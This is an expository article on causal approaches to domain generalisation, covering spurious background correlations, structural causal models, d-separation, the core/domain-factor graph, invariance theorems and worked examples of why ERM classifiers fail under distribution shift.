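# Causal graphs for domain generalisation: separating what determines the class from what varies with the domain

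## Domains, distribution shift and causal graphs

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from some sources so that it also works on data from sources not used in training. For example, a hospital may buy a system that learned to read scans from other hospitals, or a biologist may put up a camera at a site that no training photograph shows. Learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but in these cases they do not. One line of research uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what, to try to separate the patterns that will hold in a new source from those that will not.

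### The learning task

X denotes the input, such as an image, and Y its label. A *domain* is a source of data with its own joint distribution P(X, Y); papers on causality often call this an "environment". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) define the problem in their survey, *Domain Generalization*. A learner has labelled examples from one or more *source domains*. Using only these, it must find a function f from inputs to labels that makes few errors in a *target domain* whose distribution differs from that of every source domain. A typical case, described in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), is training on cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs and testing on photographs of dogs.

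Zhou and colleagues trace the problem of domain generalisation to Blanchard and colleagues, who posed it in 2011 for medical programs that sort the cells in a blood sample by type. Each patient's cells have a somewhat different distribution, so a classifier built from past patients does badly on the next one, and nobody can label fresh data for every new patient.

*Domain adaptation* is an easier task than domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, distinguish the two by their training data: both use labelled examples from the source domains, but adaptation also uses unlabelled inputs from the target domain. For example, a developer building a system for a new hospital has an adaptation problem if the hospital can send last month's scans for training, and a generalisation problem if the system must work on the day it arrives without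 them.

The default method is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the training examples, ignores which domain each came from, and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the label is yᵢ. Some papers, including *Moment Alignment* (2025), average the loss within each domain first and then across domains, so that a large hospital counts no more than a small one. ERM is well justified when the test data follow the training distribution, because by the law of large numbers the average loss of a given predictor on the sample approaches its expected loss as n grows. As Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, the standard error bounds limit the gap between a classifier's error on its training sample and its error on further data from the same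 distribution, but do not cover its error on data from other distributions.

Success therefore needs two measures. *In-distribution accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on new examples from the source domains, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is the same share in a target domain. Researchers usually estimate the second by holding one domain out of training. The PACS benchmark, for example, has 9,991 pictures in four styles (photo, art, cartoon and sketch), and a model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth without any adjustment. Some studies report the average over held-out domains, while others report the worst case, a stricter standard that causality researchers tend to use.

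A neural network predictor f can be split into two stages, f = w ∘ φ. The first stage, φ, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the *representation*, and a simple classifier w, usually the last layer, turns that list into a label. Many causal methods work on φ, because if the representation contains no information about the background, no choice of w can make the prediction depend on it.

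### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the photographs of cows show grass and most of those of camels show sand, so the network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The animal's shape determines the label, while the background is only correlated with it, and that correlation depends on where the photographs are taken. A correlation that holds in some domains and changes in others is called *spurious*. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that pooling data from different domains makes the problem worse. Two countries may differ in how often their cows stand on grass, which is evidence that the link between grass and cows is unstable, but shuffling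 the two sets of photographs together destroys that evidence.

Later papers sometimes cite the cow and camel example as an experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona actually gave a commercial image tagger a few photographs of cows and none of camels. The tagger labelled the cow in an Alpine pasture correctly but left "cow" out of its top labels for cows on a beach. The paper's main study used images from wildlife cameras, with each camera location as a domain. The cow and camel example is best treated as an illustration, and evidence that real models behave this way has to come from elsewhere.

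### Three ways for a distribution to shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y)

Kouw and Loog obtain three simple kinds of shift by letting one factor change while its partner stays fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | With cows and camels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | More photographs come from dusk, but any given photograph has the same probability of showing a cow |
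| Prior shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Camels are more common, but each species looks as it did before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | The mix of photographs is the same, but a blurred animal on grass, once almost surely a cow, is now often a camel |

These cases are idealised, and they overlap more than the table suggests. Suppose that in every hospital a certain shadow on a scan is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 4/5 probability of being ill in a hospital where half the patients are ill, but a 1/2 probability where one in five is ill. The only underlying difference between the hospitals is in P(Y), but it changes P(Y given X) too.

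Definitions of concept shift also vary. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count any change in P(Y given X) as concept shift, whether or not P(X) also changes. They include the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. Dropping the requirement that P(X) stay the same suits images better, since two collections of photographs hardly ever share the same P(X). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, also allow covariate and concept shift to occur together. However, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) explains that P(Y given X) cannot be compared across two domains for an input that can occur in only one of them, because it is undefined in the other.

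Data from the target domain makes it possible to correct for some of these shifts. A learner can make the source data match the target distribution by giving each source example the weight P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y). Under covariate shift, P(Y given X) cancels from this ratio and leaves P_target(x) / P_source(x), which can be estimated with unlabelled target images. Under prior shift, the learner needs only the class proportions. Under concept shift, P(X) cancels but P(Y given X) remains, so the learner needs labelled target data.

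Domain generalisation rules out all of these repairs because each uses information from the target domain. The learner has to assume in advance that the domains have something in common, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that methods differ mainly in what they assume is shared. The causal approach assumes that the domains share some of the processes that generate the data.

### Structural causal models

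*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives an example of a shared process. Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland record altitude A and average temperature T. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so their joint distributions differ. The distribution of T given A should be much the same in both, since the same physics makes high places cold. The distribution of A given T is less stable because it depends on how many high stations each country has. The correlation alone does not show which conditional stays stable across countries. For that, one needs to know that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

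A *structural causal model* writes such knowledge down. Each variable gets an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

in which the parents are its direct causes and Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. If two of them were dependent, some further common cause would be at work, and the model ought to include it. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which must contain no cycles.

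Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

X₁ := U₁

Y := X₁ + U₂

X₂ := Y + U₃

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. U₁ and U₂ have variance σ², and U₃ has variance 1. The graph is X₁ → Y → X₂. For example, X₁ could be the fertility of a field, Y its harvest and X₂ the harvest's weight as read from a slightly unreliable scale, each measured as a deviation from its average.

An arrow means that the variable at its tail appears in the assignment of the variable at its head, so changing the first can change the second even when everything else is held fixed. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption. Without an arrow from X₁ to X₂, we assume that fertility affects the reading only through the harvest. The sign ":=" matters because, although the last line can be rearranged into Y = X₂ − U₃, pushing down on the scale does not increase the harvest.

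An *intervention* replaces one assignment and leaves the others alone. For example, if someone jams the scale so that X₂ := 1 whatever the harvest, fertility and harvest keep their old distributions, and the expected harvest stays at 0. But if a working scale with σ² = 10 reads 1, the expected harvest rises from 0 to about 0.95, because good harvests cause high readings. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y given do(X₂ = 1)) to distinguish the intervention from the ordinary conditional P(Y given X₂ = 1).

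Interventions connect causal models to domains because, on this view, a new domain is the same system with some assignments changed. Suppose σ² is 10 in one source domain and 20 in another, and a linear regression predicts the harvest.

- From X₁ alone, the coefficient is 1 in both domains.
- From X₂ alone, it is σ²/(σ² + ½), or about 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other.
- From both together, X₁ gets 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ gets σ²/(σ² + 1), so nearly all the weight falls on the scale.

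ERM will favour the scale because it improves predictions within the source domains. At σ² = 10, the error variance is 10 with fertility alone and about 0.9 with both. If the scale is stuck at a million in a target domain, the regression on X₂ predicts a harvest of roughly 950,000, while the regression on X₁ is as accurate as it would be with a working scale. Of the three regressions, only the one on X₁ is safe against arbitrary changes to the scale, although it is less accurate in the source domains.

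All of this depends on having the right graph, which data alone may not identify. Schölkopf gives the example of a reported correlation between storks and human births across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, all three graphs can produce the same distributions over the two variables. A causal graph therefore relies partly on outside knowledge of how the data arose.

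### Reading independence from a graph

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent once the values of certain others are known, and data can contradict these implications. The rule for deriving them from the arrows alone is *d-separation*, which is based on three patterns.

In a *chain*, A → B → C, A and C are generally dependent but become independent once B is known. For example, an animal's species might determine the ground a herder keeps it on, and the ground might determine the colour of the landscape. If we already know that the ground is grass, we learn nothing more about the species from the landscape being green.

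In a *common cause* structure, A ← B → C, A and C are also dependent but become independent once B is known. If the country where a photograph was taken influences both which animal appears and what ground is under it, cows and grass tend to appear together in the pooled collection even when animal and ground are unrelated within each country.

A *common effect*, A → B ← C, behaves in the opposite way because A and C are independent until B is known, and then become dependent. If a photographer pairs animals with grounds at random, the ground gives no information about the species. But if a photograph is known to contain a large beige patch, learning that the ground is grass makes a camel more likely, since the patch is then probably not the ground.

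Statisticians call this last effect "explaining away". The tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, adds that knowing a consequence of B has the same effect as knowing B.

In larger graphs, the rule applies to paths, which are sequences of connected arrows pointing in any direction. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in Z, or a common effect where neither the effect nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z. In the harvest model, Y d-separates X₁ from X₂, so a regression of the scale's reading on harvest and fertility must give fertility a coefficient of zero, whatever σ² is.

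Two variables can be connected in a causal graph and still be statistically independent. Let X be the result of a fair coin toss, and let a second fair coin decide whether Y copies X or reverses it. X is a cause of Y, yet the two are independent, because Y comes up heads half the time whatever the value of X. The same can happen when two paths in a graph cancel exactly, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out. The assumption that no such coincidence has occurred is called *faithfulness*, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of many algorithms that try to recover a graph from data. Faithfulness is needed to infer a statistical dependence from a connection in the graph, but not to infer an independence from a known graph.

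## The standard causal graph and what it assumes

Most causal work on domain generalisation starts from one small graph, in which the same scene produces both a photograph X and its label Y. The data contain X and Y, but the two factors that produce them are hidden. The *causal factor* X_c is the part of the scene that determines the class, such as the shape of the animal. The *domain factor* X_n is everything else that affects the picture, including the ground, the weather, the camera angle and the drawing style.

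### Building the graph

Arrows run from X_c and X_n to X, because changing either the animal or the ground changes the pixels. A third arrow runs from X_c to Y. The model's main assumption is that no arrow runs from X_n to Y. For example, moving a cow from a pasture to a beach would change the photograph but not the correct label.

The graph also has no arrow from X to Y, even though labellers usually work from the photograph. Zhang and colleagues define X_c as the essential information in an image that a person relies on to choose a label, so the arrow to Y starts at X_c rather than at the pixels that carry this information.

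The graph also needs a link between X_c and X_n, because cows tend to stand on grass. Zhang and colleagues leave the source of this link open. The animal may determine the ground, as when a herder takes camels to the desert, or the ground may determine the animal, as when a photographer goes to a beach and photographs whatever lives there. A common cause, such as the country, may influence both, and several of these may apply at once. If the ground influences which animal is present, it affects the label indirectly. The graph allows this and excludes only an effect that bypasses the animal.

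To produce an example in domain d, the model draws a pair (x_c, x_n), then an image from that pair, then a label from x_c alone. The joint distribution is therefore

Pᵈ(X_c, X_n, X, Y) = Pᵈ(X_c, X_n) · P(X given X_c, X_n) · P(Y given X_c)

Only the first term depends on d. A new domain may have more camels, more sand, or more camels on sand. But in every domain, a given animal on a given ground produces the same range of photographs, and labellers give it each label with the same probability.

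It follows that Y is independent of the domain once X_c is known. Summing over all images removes the second term, because the probabilities of the images for a given pair add up to one. Summing over backgrounds then leaves

Pᵈ(X_c, Y) = Pᵈ(X_c) · P(Y given X_c)

and dividing by Pᵈ(X_c) gives Pᵈ(Y given X_c) = P(Y given X_c), with no d on the right.

D-separation gives the same answer. We add a node D for the domain, with arrows into both factors. Every path from D to Y ends with the arrow X_c → Y, because X_c is the only parent of Y and Y has no effects. Since that arrow leaves X_c, X_c cannot be a common effect on the path. Conditioning on X_c therefore blocks every path from D to Y.

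Conditioning on the image X does not generally make the class Y independent of the domain D. It leaves the chain D → X_c → Y open, and because X is a common effect of X_c and X_n, it also opens the path D → X_n → X ← X_c → Y. So P(Y given X) can change between domains even though P(Y given X_c) cannot.

### From measured causes to hidden factors

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turn the principle that an effect keeps its distribution given its causes when other things change into a method for finding causes. They cite work on the principle from 1944. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, takes measurements of the same variables in several environments and looks for sets of predictors whose regression for Y has the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set, provided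 that the environments differ through interventions on variables other than Y. Other sets may also pass the test, so the method keeps only the variables that all the passing sets share.

The harvest model from the previous section shows why the last step is needed. Suppose fertility has variance 10 in one region and 20 in another, while in both regions the noise in the harvest has variance 10 and the noise in the scale has variance 1.

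- With no predictors, the test fails, because the variance of the harvest is 20 in one region and 30 in the other.
- With the scale's reading alone, it fails, because the coefficient is about 0.952 in one region and 0.968 in the other.
- With fertility alone, it passes, because the coefficient is 1 and the error variance 10 in both regions.
- With fertility and the reading together, it also passes, because nobody has interfered with the scale.

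Fertility is the only variable in both passing sets, and it is the true cause. In the original version of the example, the noise in the harvest also changed between domains, so fertility would fail the test because the error variance would rise from 10 to 20. Changing the harvest's noise counts as an intervention on Y, which the method rules out.

Peters and colleagues also give examples from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varies noticeably more when experimenters have disabled other genes, so the empty set of predictors fails. The difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for a second gene's activity, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

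This method needs measurements of the candidate causes. In a photograph, the measured variables are pixels, and no single pixel determines whether an animal is a cow. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) explains that the direction of inference also differs. Peters and colleagues start from invariance and infer which variables are causes, whereas domain generalisation starts from a supposed causal factor and seeks a predictor that relies on it.

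Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, adapted the causal approach to images by adding hidden factors and a variable for the identity of the object. Their model consists of five assignments:

Y := k_y(D, ε_Y)

ID := k_id(Y, ε_ID)

X_core := k_core(Y, ID)

X_style := k_style(Y, ID, ε_style) + Δ

X := k_x(X_core, X_style)

ID might be a number identifying the person in a photograph. The class and the identity completely determine the core features, so two photographs of the same person wearing glasses have the same core features. The style features may differ between those photographs, and Δ is an outside intervention that can shift the style features further in a new domain. The learner does not know the domain D, but does know that at least some of the photographs show the same person.

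In this model the label is a cause of the image, which reverses the usual reading of the two-factor graph. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that the correct causal direction depends on how the data were collected. If someone labels an existing photograph, the image comes before the label, but if people are asked to photograph cows, the class comes first.

In their model, style can depend on the class even when all the data come from one source. One of their experiments shows how a classifier can fail when that dependence changes. They lowered the image quality of the training photographs of people wearing glasses. A small network trained on this data misclassified about 2% of new photographs degraded in the same way, but 65% when they instead degraded the photographs of people without glasses.

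### How the published graphs differ

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, extend the object model to several known domains. They write o for the object, d for the domain, x_c for the causal features and x_a for the features that depend on the domain:

o := g_o(y_true, ε_o, ε_od)

x_c := g_xc(o)

x_a := g_xa(d, o, ε_xa)

x := g_x(x_c, x_a, ε_x)

y := h(x_c, ε_y)

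The noise term ε_od is correlated with the domain, so individual cows can differ between countries even when their class is the same. The model also has two labels. The true class y_true helps determine which object is in front of the camera, and the recorded label y is what an annotator later writes down. Having two labels accommodates both the view that the label causes the image and the view that it doesn't. The paper's training method depends on the object because it gives photographs of the same object similar representations.

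Mahajan and colleagues regard the arrow from the object to x_a as optional, and their independence results hold with or without it. Including the arrow allows the object and x_a to be dependent within a single domain, so a camel can be more likely than a cow to stand on sand in the same country. Without it, the ground depends only on the country and on noise, so animal and ground are independent within each country.

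Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, use a simpler graph with causal factors S and non-causal factors U:

X := f(S, U, V₁)

Y := h(S, V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are noise, and S, U and V₁ are independent of one another. This independence is hard to reconcile with the paper's motivating example, in which all the giraffes in a dataset stand on grass. If S and U are independent, the ground carries no information about the species, so there is no correlation between them to mislead a classifier.

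The paper supports the independence of S and U by pointing out that intervening on U should leave S unchanged, but that is a weaker property than independence. Moving a giraffe onto sand does not change its shape, yet shape and background are still correlated if giraffes usually stand on grass. Independence is easier to defend as a goal for the representation than as a description of the photographs, and Lv and colleagues make it the first of three properties that they train their features to have. Their division into causal and non-causal factors is still in use. For example, *Causal-Tune* (2025) cites it and separates the two kinds of factor in the features of large pretrained vision models.

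In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) draw arrows from the domain to both factors. Each factor is a function of the domain and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. The domain is therefore a common cause of the two factors, which are independent within any single domain but can be correlated in data pooled across domains.

For example, suppose that in one country 80% of photographs show cows and 80% show grass, with animal and ground independent. An animal there has a 0.8 probability of being a cow whatever it stands on. In a second country both figures are 20%, and the probability is 0.2 on either ground. In an equal mixture of the two collections, cows on grass make up

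(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2 = 34%

of the photographs. Half of all the photographs show grass, so an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.68, while an animal on sand is a cow with probability 0.32. More generally, the covariance in a pooled collection is the average covariance within the domains plus the covariance between the domains' averages. In this graph the first part is always zero.

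Data can contradict this version. If the background of a photograph predicts its class within one domain, either the graph is wrong or the domain is a mixture of domains. Zhang and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that associated rulers with cancer, because malignant lesions were more common among the training images that contained a ruler. Their graph allows this link within one hospital. The graph of Vuong and colleagues does not, so defending it would require dividing the images further, perhaps by clinic, until the link disappeared.

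*Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting for Domain Generalization* (2026) takes a similar approach to object detection. It distinguishes non-causal factors that differ between datasets from those that vary within one, and argues that existing methods remove the first kind but leave the second. It proposes splitting each dataset into many small groups and treating them as domains. But splitting cannot remove every correlation. If doctors place a ruler beside a lesion because it looks suspicious, the lesion itself influences the background, and the correlation will persist in every group that contains both kinds of lesion.

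Miao, Yuan and Kuang (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Contrastive Causal Learning*, compare several earlier graphs and propose one that includes more influences of the domain. In their graph, the domain affects both the object and its category. The Arctic, for example, makes some animals more likely than others, and it also makes a bear more likely to be a polar bear. The graph also has a path from the image through prior knowledge to Y, so the domain can influence Y through the background and the image even when the category is known. The independence derived above therefore no longer holds. This problem arises because Y stands for both the example's label and the answer a model infers from the image. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by giving the prediction a separate symbol, Ŷ, whose only direct cause is X.

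| Work | Name for the causal factor | Name for the domain factor | Can the two be correlated within one domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen | Core or conditionally invariant features, X_core | Style or orthogonal features, X_style | Yes |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Causal features, X_C | Domain-dependent features, X_A | Yes, if the object influences X_A |
| Lv and colleagues | Causal factors, S | Non-causal factors, U | No |
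| Miao and colleagues | Category factor, C | Background or environment features, E | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Core factors, X^c | Non-core factors, X^n | Yes |
| Vuong and colleagues | Causal factor, Z_c | Environmental feature, Z_e | No |

Other papers use the terms content and style, which Tenenbaum and Freeman used in 1996 for what Zhang and colleagues regard as the first version of the graph. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) has causally relevant factors, "spurious or domain-dependent" factors and a third variable for unobserved nuisances. Some of these names can mislead. "Style" includes an animal's pose and location, and "domain-dependent" suggests that the causal factor does not depend on the domain, although in most of these graphs its distribution can also change with the domain.

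### When ignoring the background is optimal

The graph supports a theorem about generalisation to unseen domains. Zhang and colleagues call a predictor *causal-invariant* if it gives the same class probabilities to any two images that share a value of X_c, whatever their values of X_n. The theorem is that a causal-invariant predictor with the lowest possible expected loss in the source domain also has the lowest possible loss in the target domain, provided that every value of X_c that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

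The loss here is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. The prediction of a causal-invariant predictor depends only on x_c, so we can write it as Q(y given x_c). Its expected loss in domain d is

Σ Pᵈ(x_c) · L(x_c), where L(x_c) = −Σ P(y given x_c) log Q(y given x_c)

The first sum is over the values of X_c and the second over the labels. The expression no longer includes the distribution of backgrounds. L(x_c) does not depend on the domain, because the labelling rule is fixed, and it is smallest when Q(y given x_c) equals P(y given x_c). A predictor with the lowest possible source loss must therefore match the true label probabilities at every x_c that occurs in the source. Moving to the target changes the weights Pᵈ(x_c), but L(x_c) is already as small as possible for every x_c that occurs in the source.

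The result covers backgrounds absent from the training photographs, such as cows in snow. Accuracy can still differ between places. Suppose that annotators label adult cows correctly 99% of the time and calves 90% of the time. A predictor that answers "cow" for both will agree with the labels on 98.1% of cows in a place where nine in ten are adults, but on only 94.5% in a place where half are calves. No predictor could do better in the second place, because the extra disagreement comes from errors in the labels.

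Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for predictors that are not causal-invariant, low source loss is enough for generalisation to the target only if every *combination* of X_c and X_n in the target also occurs in the source. If the source contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, a network can reach the lowest loss by using only the ground, and neither result guarantees that it will classify a cow on sand correctly.

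The first theorem needs a condition missing from its original statement. If fog made photographs of cows and camels identical, and 80% of the animals in the source were cows, the best prediction for every source photograph would be an 80% chance of a cow. This predictor ignores the background and has the lowest possible source loss, and the source includes both animals. But in a target where 20% of the animals are cows, the best prediction is a 20% chance. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* repairs the theorem by requiring that different values of X_c almost always produce different images.

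Real networks can be far from causal-invariant. Zhang and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto different backgrounds and compared a network's predictions, using an index that is 1 when the background makes no difference and 0 when the predictions have nothing in common. The index was 0.54 for a pretrained network fine-tuned with ERM. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, raised it to 0.66. The theorem also requires the predictor to reach the lowest possible source loss, which training on a finite set cannot guarantee.

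### Where the assumptions fail

The labelling rule P(Y given X_c) must be the same in every domain. If one wildlife project labels llamas "camel" and another does not, a llama of the same shape has different labels in the two projects, and no single predictor can be right in both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that optimal generalisation is impossible if this conditional distribution changes. The assumption also fails if annotators use the background. Someone who sees a distant brown shape in a pasture may write "cow" because cows live in pastures, which adds an arrow from X_n to Y that the standard graph omits.

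What belongs in X_c depends on the task, and someone has to decide this before using the graph, because the graph itself doesn't determine it. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of being an elephant, or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Coat colour could reasonably count as part of X_n when the classes are cow and camel, but it would belong in X_c if the classes were breeds of cattle. Vuong and colleagues make a similar point about artificial changes to training images. Altering the colours is harmless for many objects but can change the meaning of a traffic light.

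The term P(X given X_c, X_n) must stay fixed too. This can still hold when switching from ordinary to thermal cameras if we treat the type of camera as part of X_n. But causal invariance then becomes harder to achieve, because the predictor must give the same answer for a thermal image of a cow as for an ordinary one, even though it may not have been trained on any thermal images.

The target must also contain no new values of X_c. If every camel in training has one hump, the theorem does not apply to camels with two. Vuong and colleagues require the training domains together to cover all possible values of the causal factor, so one country could supply the one-humped camels and another the two-humped ones. The proportions need not match those in the target. Vuong and colleagues cite a result by Ahuja and colleagues that generalisation is impossible without such overlap, even in a simple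 linear setting. Taken literally, the requirement is hard to meet, since no two cows have exactly the same shape. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* notes that it can be relaxed if approximately optimal predictions are good enough.

Finally, the image has to contain enough information about X_c to predict the label. Vuong and colleagues call their version of this assumption *label-identifiability*. It requires any two values of the causal factor that can produce the same image to have the same label probabilities. This is weaker than requiring different values to produce different images. For example, a photograph of a camel from the front may hide whether it has one hump or two, but the assumption still holds if both kinds are labelled "camel".

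A silhouette at dusk that could be a cow or a camel violates label-identifiability, so the ground is useful evidence. If the two species are equally common in one country, and 90% of cows but only 10% of camels there stand on grass, a silhouette on grass is a cow with probability 0.9. In a second country where those percentages are reversed, the probability is 0.1. A predictor that ignores the ground loses accuracy in the first country, but one that learned to use it there will usually misclassify these silhouettes in the second.

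When label-identifiability holds, P(Y given X) is the same in every domain where a given image can occur, because every value of X_c that could have produced the image implies the same label probabilities. This rules out the concept shift that the graph otherwise allows for images that the domains share, so the remaining risk comes from images that the source domains could not have produced. X_c itself is still not *identifiable*, meaning that the data do not determine it even up to harmless relabelling. Mahajan and colleagues prove that different choices of X_c can imply the same distribution of images, labels, domains and objects, even when the data include interventions on the domain.

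## Why a correlation with background fails in a new domain

In the standard graph, the background gives no further information about the class once the causal factor X_c is known, yet trained classifiers still use the background.

Networks use the background because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they have only the image to work from, and the image depends on both the animal's shape (X_c) and the background. A network must estimate the shape from the pixels, and it sometimes gets it wrong. Conditioning on an imperfect estimate of X_c does not block the path from the background through X_c to the label, so the background can help correct the estimate's mistakes.

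The same behaviour can occur even when the shape is clear, because training sets are finite and because gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the training loss, tends to learn simple patterns first.

### A worked example

Suppose that in every domain, half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and the network's estimate of the animal's shape is right 75% of the time. The background matches the class if a cow is on grass or a camel is on sand. It matches in 90% of photographs in one source domain, 80% in another and 10% in the target. The two source domains are the same size, so the background matches in 85% of the pooled source photographs. Given the class, errors in the shape estimate are independent of whether the background matches.

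By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds that the animal is a cow. A shape estimate of "cow" multiplies them by 75/25 = 3, and grass multiplies them by 85/15 = 5.67. With logarithms, the multiplications become additions:

log-odds of a cow = ±1.10 (shape) ± 1.73

where 1.10 is ln 3, 1.73 is ln 5.67, and each sign is positive if the cue points to a cow.

| Shape estimate | Background | Log-odds of a cow | Probability of a cow |
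|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Grass | 2.83 | 94% |
| Cow | Sand | −0.64 | 35% |
| Camel | Grass | 0.64 | 65% |
| Camel | Sand | −2.83 | 6% |

Since 1.73 is larger than 1.10, the background always decides the label, and the shape affects only the confidence. This classifier is 85% accurate on the pooled source data and 10% accurate in the target. A classifier that used only shape would be 75% accurate everywhere. ERM is working as intended, because no other way of combining these two cues is more accurate on the source data. More photographs from the same two places would not change the result.

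The classifier's confidence is also misleading. When the two cues agree, it gives its answer a probability of 94%. In the target domain, both cues are right in 7.5% of photographs and both are wrong in 22.5%, so these answers are correct a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the shape estimate is right 95% of the time. Its contribution rises to ln 19 = 2.94, above the background's 1.73, so the classifier always follows the shape. It scores 95% in all three domains, and the failure disappears. With two yes-or-no cues, the best classifier follows whichever is more reliable in the pooled source data, so it switches from background to shape when the shape estimate's accuracy passes 85%.

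Even then, the background affects the probabilities. An animal that looks like a cow gets a 99% probability of being one when it stands on grass, but only 77% when it stands on sand. A system that acted only on predictions above 90% would miss about nine in ten cows in the target domain.

### Raising the strength of the cue

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates a similar problem and gradually strengthens the misleading cue. A shape feature determines the label, and a colour feature agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the target. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's training accuracy climbs towards 99% and its target accuracy falls to 14%. A predictor that uses only shape stays near 85% in both domains.

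Part of that fall comes from the design, because a stronger correlation in training also means a more extreme reversal in the target. At p = 0.98, colour agrees with the label in only 2% of target examples, so a classifier that always followed colour would score 2%. The actual score of 14% suggests that a very clear shape can still outweigh the colour.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital, using real records from intensive care units in the United States to which they had added a misleading cue. The cue was the correct answer, altered to be wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in three training regions and for 90% in the target region. The score was the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as being at higher risk than one who survived,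 so 0.5 is chance. ERM scored 0.879 without the cue and 0.305 with it. When the cue's error rates in training were raised to 20%, 30% and 40%, ERM scored 0.694. The other measurements were still in the records, but the model used them much less when it had an easier guide to the answer.

### What the source domains reveal

In the worked example, the background's agreement with the class falls from 90% in the first source domain to 80% in the second, which is evidence that the background is unreliable. The best weight for the background falls from ln 9 = 2.20 to ln 4 = 1.39, while the best weight for the shape is 1.10 in both domains. Methods that use several domains look for such differences, which pooling the data hides.

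Choosing the classifier that does best in its worst source domain still favours the background, which gives at least 80% accuracy in both source domains, compared with 75% for shape. To prefer shape, a learner has to treat the ten-point drop in the background classifier's accuracy between source domains as a sign that a much larger drop is possible in a new domain.

More variation between source domains can also help a method that doesn't compare them. Zhang and colleagues altered the recorded weights of their intensive care patients by adding noise that was correlated with the outcome. When they made the strength of this correlation differ more between training regions, ERM's score in the target rose from 0.388 to 0.556. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to exploit differences between domains, improved by almost the same amount, from 0.386 to 0.557. ERM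 probably improved because a cue whose strength varies more predicts the outcome less well in the pooled data, so the model relies on it less. It cannot have gained by comparing regions, because it ignores which region a patient comes from.

### Shortcuts when the shape is clear

A classifier may not learn to use an object's shape, even when the shape is clear. *Shortcut learning* is the tendency of networks to rely on surface patterns instead of the features that define the task. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits the term to Geirhos and colleagues, who wrote *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A common explanation for shortcut learning is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to favour simple functions.

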